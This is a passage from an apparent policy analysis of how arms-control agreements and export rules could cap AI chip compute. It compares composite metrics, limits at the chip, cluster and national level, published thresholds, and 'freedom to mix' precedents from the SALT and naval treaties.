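The most obvious basis for weights is speed on a benchmark. McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, argued that a composite score should add times, not rates. Adding rates lets a computer improve its score without limit by improving one component, even though the slower components come to dominate the time that a real job takes. He proposed

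$$\text{effective throughput} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{b}{B}},$$

where *P* is peak throughput, *B* is memory bandwidth and *b* is the number of bytes the job fetches per operation. The weight *b* is a property of the work, so someone has to estimate it. McCalpin, who was at IBM, fitted it to 939 published results from a set of scientific programs, and the formula then predicted their speeds with a typical error of 16%.

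The fit was less stable than that accuracy suggests. For processors with large caches, *b* was 0.16, but an earlier round of the same exercise had given 0.33. McCalpin also used a made-up example from fluid dynamics to show that the weights could reverse a ranking. When the program sent long messages between processors, a cluster scored 45 and a large shared-memory machine scored 23. With short messages, the cluster scored 13 and the shared-memory machine scored 21.

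A formula that predicts speed well can still make a poor cap. If the reference chip divides its time equally between arithmetic and memory traffic, the time-based score is 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*), where *x* and *y* are a chip's throughput and memory bandwidth relative to the reference. A chip with half the reference throughput can never score more than 1, so a cap of 1 would let it have unlimited memory bandwidth. Slow arithmetic would hold the chip back on the mixed job, as the score predicts, but the owner could use the chip for decode instead, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. A regulator who wants to restrain a chip's owner therefore has to consider the work that suits the chip best, which qualifies Ning and Wentzlaff's finding that combined metrics can narrow the range of performance 42-fold.

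The weights could also be based on cost. If each weight matched the cost of adding one unit of a property, a designer at the limit who traded one property for another would save about as much on the first as they spent on the second. But prices change for reasons unrelated to what chips can do. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory since 2025 would have increased the weight on memory bandwidth without making any chip faster. Chinese and American companies also pay different prices, so each government would prefer weights based on its own companies' prices.

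Governments could instead weight properties by military value, as naval negotiators tried to do with a "yardstick" for cruisers in 1929. For AI, each side would have to reveal which work it most wants to stop the other from doing. It would also have an incentive to exaggerate the value of whatever its rival's chips do best.

### Why weights go stale

Even accurate weights stop being accurate when chips do different work. For example, McCalpin's method of adding times gives very different answers for how many H20s match a million H100s:

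| Share of the H100's time on throughput-limited work | Speed of one H20 relative to an H100 | H20s equal to a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in most training and prefill | 0.15 | 6.7 million |
| 50% | 0.27 | 3.8 million |
| 10% | 0.70 | 1.4 million |
| None, as in decode for one user | 1.19 | 0.84 million |

A treaty that fixed its weights when training was the main workload would let a country hold eight times as many H20s as a treaty that fixed its weights for single-user decode.

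The mix is now moving towards decode. Ali and colleagues point out that an AI agent works through a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. Batching lets a chip serve more agents but does not make any one of them finish sooner. For an agent that writes more than about a hundred tokens per step, decode takes up most of the computing time. Faster decode helps little when the agent spends longer waiting for its tools than writing. The right weight on memory bandwidth therefore depends partly on how quickly those tools respond.

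The effective weights in a weighted sum can also drift while the work stays the same. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, five years of progress would multiply a chip's throughput by about 11 and its memory bandwidth by about 2.8. If the two started with equal weights, throughput would then supply 80% of a new chip's score. A weighted product avoids this because a 10% increase in a given property always multiplies the score by the same factor.

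### Earlier single scores for computers

Export officials used a single score for computers long before AI chips. From 1991 to 2006, American rules relied on Composite Theoretical Performance, or CTP, which counted millions of theoretical operations per second. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the export regulations as of 2001, gives the formula. An exporter started with the rate *R* at which each processor could calculate and adjusted it for the number of bits in each operation:

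$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{\text{bits}}{96}\right).$$

A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. The exporter then added up the processors, from fastest to slowest:

$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2\,TP_2 + \dots + C_n\,TP_n.$$

The coefficient *C* was 0.75 for processors that shared memory. For processors joined only by data links, it was

$$C_i = a_i \times \min\left(\frac{S_i}{20},\ 1\right),$$

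where *S* is the total speed of a processor's links in megabytes per second, and *a* fell in steps from 0.75 for the earliest processors to 0.30 for those after the 256th. CTP was thus a weighted index of throughput and interconnect.

A system of 100 linked processors that each score 1,000 has a CTP of 59,650 with 20 MB/s links and 34,450 with 10 MB/s links. The score falls by less than half because the formula ignores link speed for the first 12 processors of this power. Links faster than 20 MB/s don't raise the score. But by 2001 the same regulations had a separate entry for external links above 1.25 GB/s, more than 60 times that speed, so the interconnect term no longer distinguished fast networks from mediocre ones.

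CTP also overrated cheap processors. By the 2000s, ordinary microprocessors had special instructions for sound and video that performed many short operations at once. According to the Federal Register, counting these operations overstated the machines' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The adjustment for bits made this worse. A processor scored a third higher for doing two 32-bit operations than for doing one 64-bit operation, whereas TPP would score them equally. Calculating CTP sometimes required a manufacturer's secret design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the computer industry had complained for years that the measure was out of date.

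In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, accepted it unanimously. The formula is

$$APP = W_1R_1 + W_2R_2 + \dots + W_nR_n,$$

where *R* is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the 0.9 reflects the share of peak speed that vector machines reached on applications of interest. Officials based the 0.3 on how other machines compared over a range of programs. Military value affected the limit as well, which they set at 0.75 after reviewing what the Departments of Defense and Energy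 bought and used. They also took account of the commodity clusters that China could already build.

APP accounts for interconnect only by whether the network joining the servers is standard or specially designed. The score covers every processor if the network is specially designed, but only the fastest server if it is a standard one such as Ethernet. The guide's example server, with four 2.6 GHz processors, scores 0.00624, and so does an Ethernet cluster of any number of these servers. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed scores 6.39, more than eight times the limit. The rule was easy to apply, but it gave buyers a strong reason to improve standard networks.

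The formula has no term for memory. Since 1999, officials had considered scores that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but these were hard to define or needed even more confidential data than CTP did. Those objections are weaker today, because manufacturers publish the memory bandwidth of their AI chips and the January 2026 rule defines how to count it.

Replacing the formula also meant restating every threshold. For some of the lesser thresholds, officials found a processor that scored at the old limit and calculated its score under the new formula. A limit of 6 million theoretical operations per second, about the level of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 on the new scale.

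APP is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes values for its server processors. But it is a poor measure of AI chips because it leaves out short operations, which are most of what they do. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero however fast it is. Nvidia has also given 64-bit arithmetic a lower priority. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, compared with 1.43 years for 16-bit speed. Counting short operations was also a problem for CTP, and is part of the reason it became outdated.

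### Comparing the rules

A single score contains as many numbers as a list of separate ceilings, even though it seems simpler to negotiate. For four properties, the list needs four ceilings, while a weighted sum or product needs three relative weights and a limit. The weights are harder to agree on because they depend on a judgement about what the chips will do, whereas each ceiling applies to a property shown on a datasheet.

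| Rule | Resistance to substitution | Numbers to agree for four properties | Effect of a measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ceilings | No trading, but the far corner is open | 4 | Affects only the property measured |
| Separate ceilings with a sum limit | Trading only along the sloping edge | 5, plus a weight if the units differ | Can spread between the properties in the sum |
| Limit on the largest value | Same as separate ceilings | A reference chip and 1 limit | Same as separate ceilings |
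| Weighted sum | Trading at a fixed rate | 4 | Can spread to any property |
| Weighted product | Trading at an improving rate, with no maximum | 4 | Can spread to any property |
| Ratio | Ties two properties together, but does not limit size | 1 for each pair | An error in either property changes the result |

Measurement errors do more damage under an index because an error in one quantity can loosen the limit on another. If inspectors measure memory bandwidth 10% too low, separate ceilings let a chip exceed its memory bandwidth limit by 11%, but its throughput limit doesn't change. Under an equally weighted sum, inspectors would record a chip with throughput *x* = 0.1 and memory bandwidth *y* = 1.9 as having *y* = 1.71. The owner could then raise *x* to 0.29, almost tripling the chip's throughput.

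Separate ceilings are therefore the better starting point for rivals who disagree about what AI chips are for, provided that a chip that reaches every ceiling at once would not be much more capable than the chips each side already has. If it would be, a limit on the sum of several properties can easily rule it out, but only when those properties share a unit. Most of the six pairs among the four properties would need an exchange rate between unlike units, such as gigabytes and watts. Memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth are the natural pair for a sum limit because they share a unit and designers can shift traffic between them.

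## Should the limits apply to a chip, a cluster or a country?

A limit restricts different things depending on whether it applies to a chip, a cluster or a country. A throughput limit on each chip slows every chip, but a country can make up for that by buying more. A limit on each cluster restricts the size of the largest training run but not the number of clusters. A national limit restricts the total hardware a country has but lets its government put all of it into one cluster.

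Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. As one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. If the country had to divide them into 100 clusters that could not work together, each would need about 290 days.

Dividing the fleet does much less to limit how many people or agents it can serve. A cluster of 16 H100s has 1.28 TB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits and some key-value caches. The country could run a copy of that model on each of 62,500 such clusters, though less efficiently than in large linked groups.

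### Which properties can be summed

Throughput, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and power can be summed across a fleet of chips. A national total for any of them describes how much work the fleet can do on many jobs at once, but not how fast it can do one job, which also depends on how the chips are connected.

Total interconnect bandwidth is a poor measure of how many chips can work together. If 1,024 H100s were split among 128 servers with no network between them, no job could use more than eight chips. Yet at 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth per chip, counting both directions, their links would total about 922 TB/s. Adding a network with 50 GB/s per chip in each direction would raise that total by only 11%, but would let all 1,024 chips work as one training cluster.

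Bisection bandwidth is a better measure for a cluster. It is the number of bytes per second that can pass between two equal halves of the chips, using the split that cuts the least bandwidth. In the example, the network raises it from zero to about 26 TB/s in each direction. The measure has no clear meaning for a country whose clusters aren't connected.

Performance density is a ratio, so adding it up across chips makes no sense, and a limit on its average would be easy to evade. A country with a million H100s has an average density of 19.4. It could lower that to the American threshold of 5.92 by storing 2.3 million non-working dies of the same size.

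| Property | One chip | One cluster | One country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Datasheet figure | Sum | Sum |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | Datasheet figure | Sum | Sum |
| Power | Rating | Sum of ratings, or a meter at the site | Sum, if every site uses the same definition |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Total of the chip's links | Bisection bandwidth | No useful total |
| Performance density | TPP divided by die area | No useful total | No useful total |

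### Published thresholds in H100-equivalents

The last column below gives the most Rubins that fit under each threshold.

| Rule or proposal | What it counts | TPP | H100-equivalents | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | One cluster | 253,440 | 16 | 1 |
| US rule, November 2026 | Computing that linked data centres provide to Chinese companies | 12,000,000 | 758 | 85 |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Small orders by one buyer in a year | 26,900,000 | 1,698 | 192 |
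| | One vetted company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 4,521 |
| | One country's allocation, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 5,642 |
| | One vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 36,171 |

#### Sixteen H100-equivalents

The smallest threshold is in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, on the If Anyone Builds It website. The draft requires countries to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. It doesn't limit the number of clusters, so it doesn't cap the total number of chips.

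The notes to the draft explain the choice of 16 H100s. The draft requires oversight of training from 10²² operations and bans training above 10²⁴. At 8 bits and half of peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one, so someone with an undeclared cluster could reach the first but would struggle to reach the second. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that clusters below 100 chips may be hard to find, and allows for lowering the threshold to eight.

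#### Twelve million TPP

Until November 2026, American export rules barely restricted rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy.

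The Bureau changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts providing that much also needs a licence. Those that already provided that much have 90 days to get one.

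The threshold is far below what frontier training requires. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 757 H100s would need about eight months to train Llama 3 70B and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could still serve many users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

Because the threshold counts only throughput, the same 12,000,000 TPP can represent very different hardware:

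| | Rubin | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 85 | 757 | 5,067 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,632 | 2,536 | 20,268 |
| Memory capacity, TB | 24 | 61 | 486 |
| Rated power, MW | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The H20 column understates the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control covers chips listed under 3A090 for their processing performance. The H20 falls below the performance thresholds, so a data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s.

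The rule also doesn't limit the number of data centres. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100-equivalents in each of 100 unconnected data centres, or 70,000 in total, without crossing the threshold at any of them. It could not easily train one large model on them but could run many copies of a smaller one.

#### The Diffusion Rule's allocations

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) set quantity limits for most of the world. The United States and 18 close partners had few restrictions, and China remained under the existing ban. Every other country received an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents, through 2027. A government that gave the United States security assurances could receive up to twice that amount.

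Several large quantities did not count towards this national allocation, so it did not cap a country's total. Each data-centre company that passed an American security review had a separate allocation in every country where it operated, rising from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Several such companies could operate in the same country, and five at the 2027 limit would have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents there, 32 times the national allocation.

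Small orders were also exempt, so each buyer could receive about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The Bureau counted only licensed chips towards a country's allocation, so ten buyers who each ordered the maximum for three years would have matched the whole national allocation without using any of it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that less advanced chips such as the H20 did not count either.

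The company allocations make more sense as cluster limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security set them by estimating the cluster needed to train the most advanced models, then allowing a cluster about 12 months behind that. The allocations increase eightfold over two years, which shows how quickly officials expected frontier clusters to grow and suggests that a fixed cluster ceiling might soon need revision.

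For companies from the United States and its partners, the rule instead limited the share of their computing power that they could place abroad. A vetted company could put at most 25% outside the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one non-partner country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits restrict how a company distributes its chips, but the number it can place in each country grows with its total. A company with one million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in a single non-partner country, and one with ten million could have placed 700,000.

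The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework Global Implications and Unintended Consequences* (2025) argued that, after DeepSeek's success, a national limit of 50,000 chips would not prevent the development of a top model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, only 4% of that limit. The argument is right about a single training run, which a national limit was never likely to stop. It is weaker as an argument against national limits in general, because a developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve users, and needs more of them as it succeeds.

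The Bureau never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in the November 2026 rule.

### Limits set as a share of American computing

A limit can also be a fraction of what another country has, like the 50% share in the January 2026 rule. All units of a product normally have the same TPP, so the rule allows China one chip for every two shipped to American customers since the product's launch.

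The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this share to each product separately, so the rule sets no national total. Suppose American customers had received two million H200s and 300,000 MI325Xs. China could then receive a million H200s and 150,000 MI325Xs, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Another eligible product would add to that, and chips made in China would not count toward the limit. The allowance also never shrinks, because American chips count even after their owners scrap them. But the newest American chips aren't eligible, so imports under the rule would give China much less than half the American total.

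Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had proposed a true total five months earlier. His letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), combined two limits:

- American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than the best that China itself produces in commercial quantities. Officials would compare TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and update the threshold using a yearly intelligence assessment.
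- China's total computing power, including both imported and Chinese-made chips, could not exceed 10% of America's.

Moolenaar argued that earlier policy had focused too much on particular chips and too little on the total. He wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". His pairing of chip limits with a national limit does prevent this, since a Chinese company could no longer replace one strong chip with seven weak ones once the country had reached its 10% limit. The chip limits would also stop sales of designs like the H800 and H20 if their memory or links were much better than those of Chinese chips.

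The pairing still leaves a gap between the two levels. Let *x* and *y* be a chip's throughput and memory bandwidth, each relative to the chip-level ceiling, so neither can exceed 1. If the letter's "aggregate computing power" means throughput, and the national limit is *T*, a country with *n* identical chips must satisfy

$$nx \le T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{total memory bandwidth} = ny \le \frac{T}{x}.$$

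Lower throughput per chip allows the fleet to include more chips, and each can still have memory bandwidth at the ceiling. At *x* = 0.15, the fleet could have 6.7 times the memory bandwidth of one built from chips at both ceilings. Closing this gap requires a national limit on total memory bandwidth as well.

The total would also leave out rented chips. Moolenaar would apply the chip thresholds to American cloud services used by Chinese customers, but his 10% limit covers only Chinese production and chips sold into China. His proposal also doesn't limit concentration, so China could put its whole allowance into one cluster.

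The United States would have limited power to enforce the 10% share alone. It could refuse to sell China more chips, but that would not bring the total back down once Chinese factories produced enough to exceed the limit by themselves. The letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with about 14 million that American companies were deploying, so the problem seemed distant at the time. An agreement would require China to apply the limit to its own production, and it is hard to imagine China accepting a fixed 10% share.

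### Splitting a cluster on paper

Any limit on clusters gives owners a reason to describe one large cluster as several small ones. They can put the chips in neighbouring buildings, register them under different companies, or divide the network that connects them. The definition of a cluster has to cover all of these arrangements.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* treats chips as networked if they meet any one of three tests:

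- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, which is about 3.1 GB/s;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

A cluster is covered if it meets any one of the tests, so an owner who wants to avoid the limits has to meet none of them. The location test is the easiest to check, but it can group unconnected chips. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building form a covered cluster, even if unrelated companies own them and no cable connects them.

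The bandwidth test would not stop two small groups of chips from training together, even though a single chip in a large training cluster often has a network link 16 times as fast as the test's threshold. Suppose two groups of 16 H100s in different cities train a 70-billion-parameter model with a shared batch of 16 million tokens. At 40% of peak, each group calculates for about nine minutes per step. They then exchange 280 GB of gradients, which takes 90 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link and reduces their training speed by about 14%.

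The test becomes more effective with more groups, because it adds up the bandwidth of all their links. Ten groups sharing the same batch would calculate for less than two minutes per step and exchange gradients for more than thirteen minutes. For two groups, the draft has to rely on testing whether they perform workloads together, which depends on what the chips are doing as well as how they are wired.

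The November rule uses a similar test of function, without a bandwidth figure. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This avoids a number that better training methods could make obsolete, but it is vague enough to cover too much or too little. A large cloud company routinely copies data between its sites, so all of them might count as one data centre. If all three parts of the description are required, the company might avoid this by no longer replicating data.

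The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That could simplify compliance without changing how much computing those customers receive. The definition is also unclear about links that a customer creates. A company renting from 100 independent operators could use its own software to balance work among them, and the operators might not know.

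Counting by owner or user catches some of this. The Diffusion Rule added up everything that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned to work out its location shares. The November rule looks at where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Neither method works well against independent companies that cooperate by contract, so a definition based on ownership can supplement one based on the network but can't replace it.

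### A layered design

An agreement could use each level for the properties it handles best:

| Level | Limits | Main route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Total throughput, memory bandwidth and power | Buying more chips, or chips with much more memory bandwidth |
| Cluster | Throughput, with a definition of linked chips | Concentrating the national total in one training run |
| Chip | Interconnect bandwidth | Building chips that are easy to join into larger clusters |

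Suppose a country's total throughput and memory bandwidth were limited to those of a million H100s, and no cluster could exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents. The bandwidth limit would allow the country about 840,000 H20s, instead of the 6.7 million that the throughput limit alone would allow. Whatever chips it chose, it would need at least 100 clusters to use its full throughput allowance. A sublimit, like those in SALT II, could allow a few clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents while keeping most of the country's chips in clusters below that size.

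Limiting each chip's throughput adds little to a limit on the national total, but it makes secret clusters bulkier. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents takes about 114 Rubins, which fit in two racks, or nearly 6,700 H20s, which need a substantial building. That could be a reason to limit new chip designs even when their throughput already counts toward the national total.

Officials have already considered both the chip and the cluster when judging a single export. Under the Diffusion Rule's notification procedure for less powerful chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to check whether a chip's TPP exceeded 2,800 or its memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 GB/s. It also asked about the total TPP of the cluster the chip would join. A treaty could not depend on such case-by-case judgement, and would have to turn each of these questions into a rule.

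Such a design is hard to negotiate and run. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a rule that determined who could import chips, how many, where they could go and how owners had to secure them. Industry and several American partners protested, and the next administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. Each layer gave somebody a new reason to object, though political objections to ranking allies probably mattered more than the number of layers.

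Each level also needs its own counting rules, and an exemption at one level can undo a limit at another. The Diffusion Rule's national allocation did little to limit a country's total once vetted companies had separate allocations. The rule also stopped counting chips once their owners resold them. That would make sense for resale abroad, but it would let a country reduce its official total by moving chips between domestic companies. An agreed national limit would have to count every chip in the country, whoever owned it.

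Governments would then have to decide which country a chip belongs to. If a Chinese company rents 50,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, they would count toward Malaysia's total if chips are counted by location, and toward China's if they are counted by user. Counting only by location would let both sides expand in countries outside the agreement. Using both methods would count some chips twice, though that may be acceptable if it discourages overseas clusters.

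Small owners would bear a burden out of proportion to their computing power. Under the draft treaty, a university with three H100 servers might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this is tolerable because cloud customers already work that way. It also suggests starting with larger clusters, with declarations due within 10 days for those above 100,000 H100-equivalents and within another 30 days for those above 10,000. The delay would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give a government time to split up and hide smaller clusters before their deadline.

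If negotiators can agree on limits at only two levels, national totals and cluster limits would restrain more than chip limits paired with either one. Together they cap how many agents a country can run and how large a model it can train. But chip limits are far easier to apply at a border, which is why export officials began with them.

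## How much freedom should each side have to mix its chips?

Limits on national totals for throughput, memory bandwidth and power let each government choose which chips make up those totals. Arms negotiators called this kind of choice "freedom to mix". In the example below, a country that mixes specialised chips gets 60% more work from the same totals than one that buys only balanced chips.

### Moving missiles to sea

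An American interagency study from the start of the SALT talks (National Security Archive, 1969) described freedom to mix as substituting one kind of weapon for another within a fixed total. The main case was replacing missiles in silos with missiles on submarines, or the reverse.

The two countries had different reasons to want it. American officials feared that accurate Soviet missiles would eventually threaten their silos, and submarines were then almost impossible to destroy in a first strike. According to the study, the Soviet Union had an even better case. It had far fewer missiles on submarines, no forward bases for those submarines, and many weakly protected launchers on land that it could usefully trade in.

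Freedom to mix also made equal totals possible for sides with different forces. In late 1972 the United States had about 2,200 long-range missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had about 2,500, with far more of them in silos. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II* recounts that American officials adopted equal totals "with freedom to mix" as their basic position. Equal limits on every type would have made each side scrap weapons it valued or build ones it didn't want.

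In practice, the freedom was mostly one-way. The 1972 agreement let a country replace older launchers on land with submarine tubes but not the reverse, because it banned new silos. In effect, the ban also kept either side from relocating a silo, according to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). Under the 1974 Vladivostok terms, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*, each side was "free to determine the composition" of its 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, but the same sentence kept the ban on new land-based launchers. A country could therefore switch between submarines and bombers in either direction but could not add silos.

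The 1969 study also recorded objections. If a new submarine appeared, the other side would not know whether it was a legal substitution or an illegal addition until it had confirmed that an equal number of old launchers was gone. Opponents also expected each side to use the option simply because the other might. Moorer (1971) reported in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that the heads of the US Army and Air Force opposed a common total for land and sea missiles because it would let the Soviet Union keep replacing ageing launchers. They wanted to stop all launcher construction for two years instead, but accepted that an agreement would have to provide for freedom to mix after that. AI chips age much faster than missiles, so a ban on substitution would become impractical sooner.

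### The London Naval Treaty's transfer clause

Naval negotiators tried a more limited version in 1930. The London Naval Treaty gave the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan a separate tonnage allowance for each category of warship. Article 17 let them transfer tonnage between destroyers and light cruisers (those with guns of 6.1 inches or less), up to 10% of the allowance of the category receiving it (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

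| Tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Most that could move into light cruisers | 14,350 | 19,220 | 10,045 |
| Most that could move into destroyers | 15,000 | 15,000 | 10,550 |

The clause covered destroyers and light cruisers, which were neighbouring types of ship. A vessel of up to 1,850 tons with guns no larger than 5.1 inches was a destroyer, and a slightly bigger one was a light cruiser, so a small transfer barely changed what a navy could do. The clause did not cover heavy cruisers or submarines. In notes exchanged that spring, the governments also agreed that a navy could replace old heavy cruisers only with heavy cruisers, and old light cruisers only with light ones.

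Article 18 made one exception, for the United States. For each of the last three heavy cruisers it was entitled to build, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. The heavy cruisers were to average 10,000 tons, so each ton could be exchanged for about one and a half tons of light cruiser.

This odd figure seems to have come from politics. If the United States made all three exchanges, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's 339,000. The negotiators apparently worked backwards from equal totals, so the figure is little guide to how many light cruisers could match a heavy one in battle.

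The looser Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 limited Germany to 35% of British naval tonnage. The two governments had to agree at the time to any change in that ratio for a particular category of ship. The exception was submarines, where Germany could build up to equality with Britain if its total tonnage stayed within the 35% limit.

### A fleet of two chips

Suppose a country may have no more throughput, memory bandwidth or rated power than a million balanced chips. It can also buy two invented specialised chips, whose specifications are relative to the balanced one:

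| Chip | Throughput | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Throughput-heavy | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Memory-heavy | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that a balanced chip needs one hour of prefill and one hour of decode for each unit of work. Assume that prefill speed depends only on throughput, that decode speed depends only on memory bandwidth, and that each chip does one phase at a time.

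Let *a* be the number of throughput-heavy chips and *m* the number of memory-heavy ones, both in thousands, with subscripts *p* and *d* for chips assigned to prefill and decode. The country wants to maximise *z*, the thousands of units it completes per hour, subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
2a_p + 0.25m_p &\ge z && \text{(prefill)}\\
0.5a_d + 1.5m_d &\ge z && \text{(decode)}\\
2a + 0.25m &\le 1{,}000 && \text{(throughput)}\\
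0.5a + 1.5m &\le 1{,}000 && \text{(memory bandwidth)}\\
a + 0.8m &\le 1{,}000 && \text{(power)}
\end{aligned}
$$

where *a* = *a*ₚ + *a*_d, *m* = *m*ₚ + *m*_d, and no quantity is negative. This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums. The best results are:

| Fleet, thousands of chips | Throughput used | Bandwidth used | Power used | Work per hour, thousands |
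|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 500 throughput-heavy | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 200 |
| 667 memory-heavy | 167 | 1,000 | 533 | 143 |
| 400 throughput-heavy and 533 memory-heavy | 933 | 1,000 | 827 | 800 |

The throughput-heavy chips do badly alone because 400,000 of the 500,000 have to work on decode, where their slow memory holds them back. The memory-heavy chips have the opposite problem. In the mixed fleet each type does only the work that suits it, and the country completes four times as much as with throughput-heavy chips alone and 5.6 times as much as with memory-heavy chips alone.

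Memory bandwidth is the binding limit on the mixed fleet. Raising the bandwidth total by 1% would raise output by 1%, while raising the throughput or power total would not change output. If the agreement cut the power total by 30%, power would become the binding limit and output would fall to about 677,000.

The gain also depends on the ratio of decode to prefill in the work. If each unit needed three hours of decode for every hour of prefill, the balanced fleet would complete 250,000 units an hour and the best mix about 308,000, a gain of only 23%.

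The model understates the output of balanced chips because it leaves out overlap between prefill and decode. Operators can process a long prompt in pieces alongside decode, so that a chip uses its arithmetic units and its memory at the same time. With perfect overlap, the balanced fleet would complete a million units an hour and mixing would gain nothing. Real systems fall well short of that, partly because pieces of prefill delay users waiting for their next token.

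### Specialised chips on the market

A few years ago this question would have been largely theoretical, because companies sold few chips specialised for one phase. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, estimates that combining different designs could have raised throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times, yet every major chip company kept shipping uniform ones. Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, blames long design cycles and the commercial pressure to sell a single product. He is promoting automated chip design, so he has a reason to emphasise what human designers missed, but a roofline calculation was enough to show the basic opportunity.

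In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses cheaper graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. The same month, Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same arithmetic throughput but different memory bandwidths. The version for prefill has 1.6 TB/s, and the version for decode and training has 4 TB/s.

The decode chips of 2026 are far more specialised. Nvidia's Groq 3 stores a model's weights in static memory (SRAM) on the processor. Ali and colleagues list 150 TB/s of bandwidth for each chip, about 45 times an H100's, but only 0.5 GB of memory. A rack of 256 holds 128 GB, less than one Rubin GPU. Nvidia therefore sells the racks only for use with Rubin GPUs, which handle prefill. Nvidia says the racks give 35 times the decode throughput per megawatt of ordinary GPUs. Amazon says that pairing its own prefill chips with Cerebras hardware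 gives about five times as much high-speed output from the same space. Both are sales figures, and the sellers chose the comparisons. Still, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to Groq's design, which suggests it expects customers to buy mixed fleets.

### Do the totals make mixing harmless?

One can argue that an agreement doesn't need to restrict the mix at all. Each chip uses up some of every total, so a country that buys more of one type can buy fewer of another, and it never exceeds the limits the other side accepted.

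This is largely right for training, because throughput usually limits a large training run and no mix of chips can exceed the national throughput allowance. The best mix for prefill and decode is a little worse for training than the balanced fleet, because 13% of that allowance goes to memory-heavy chips.

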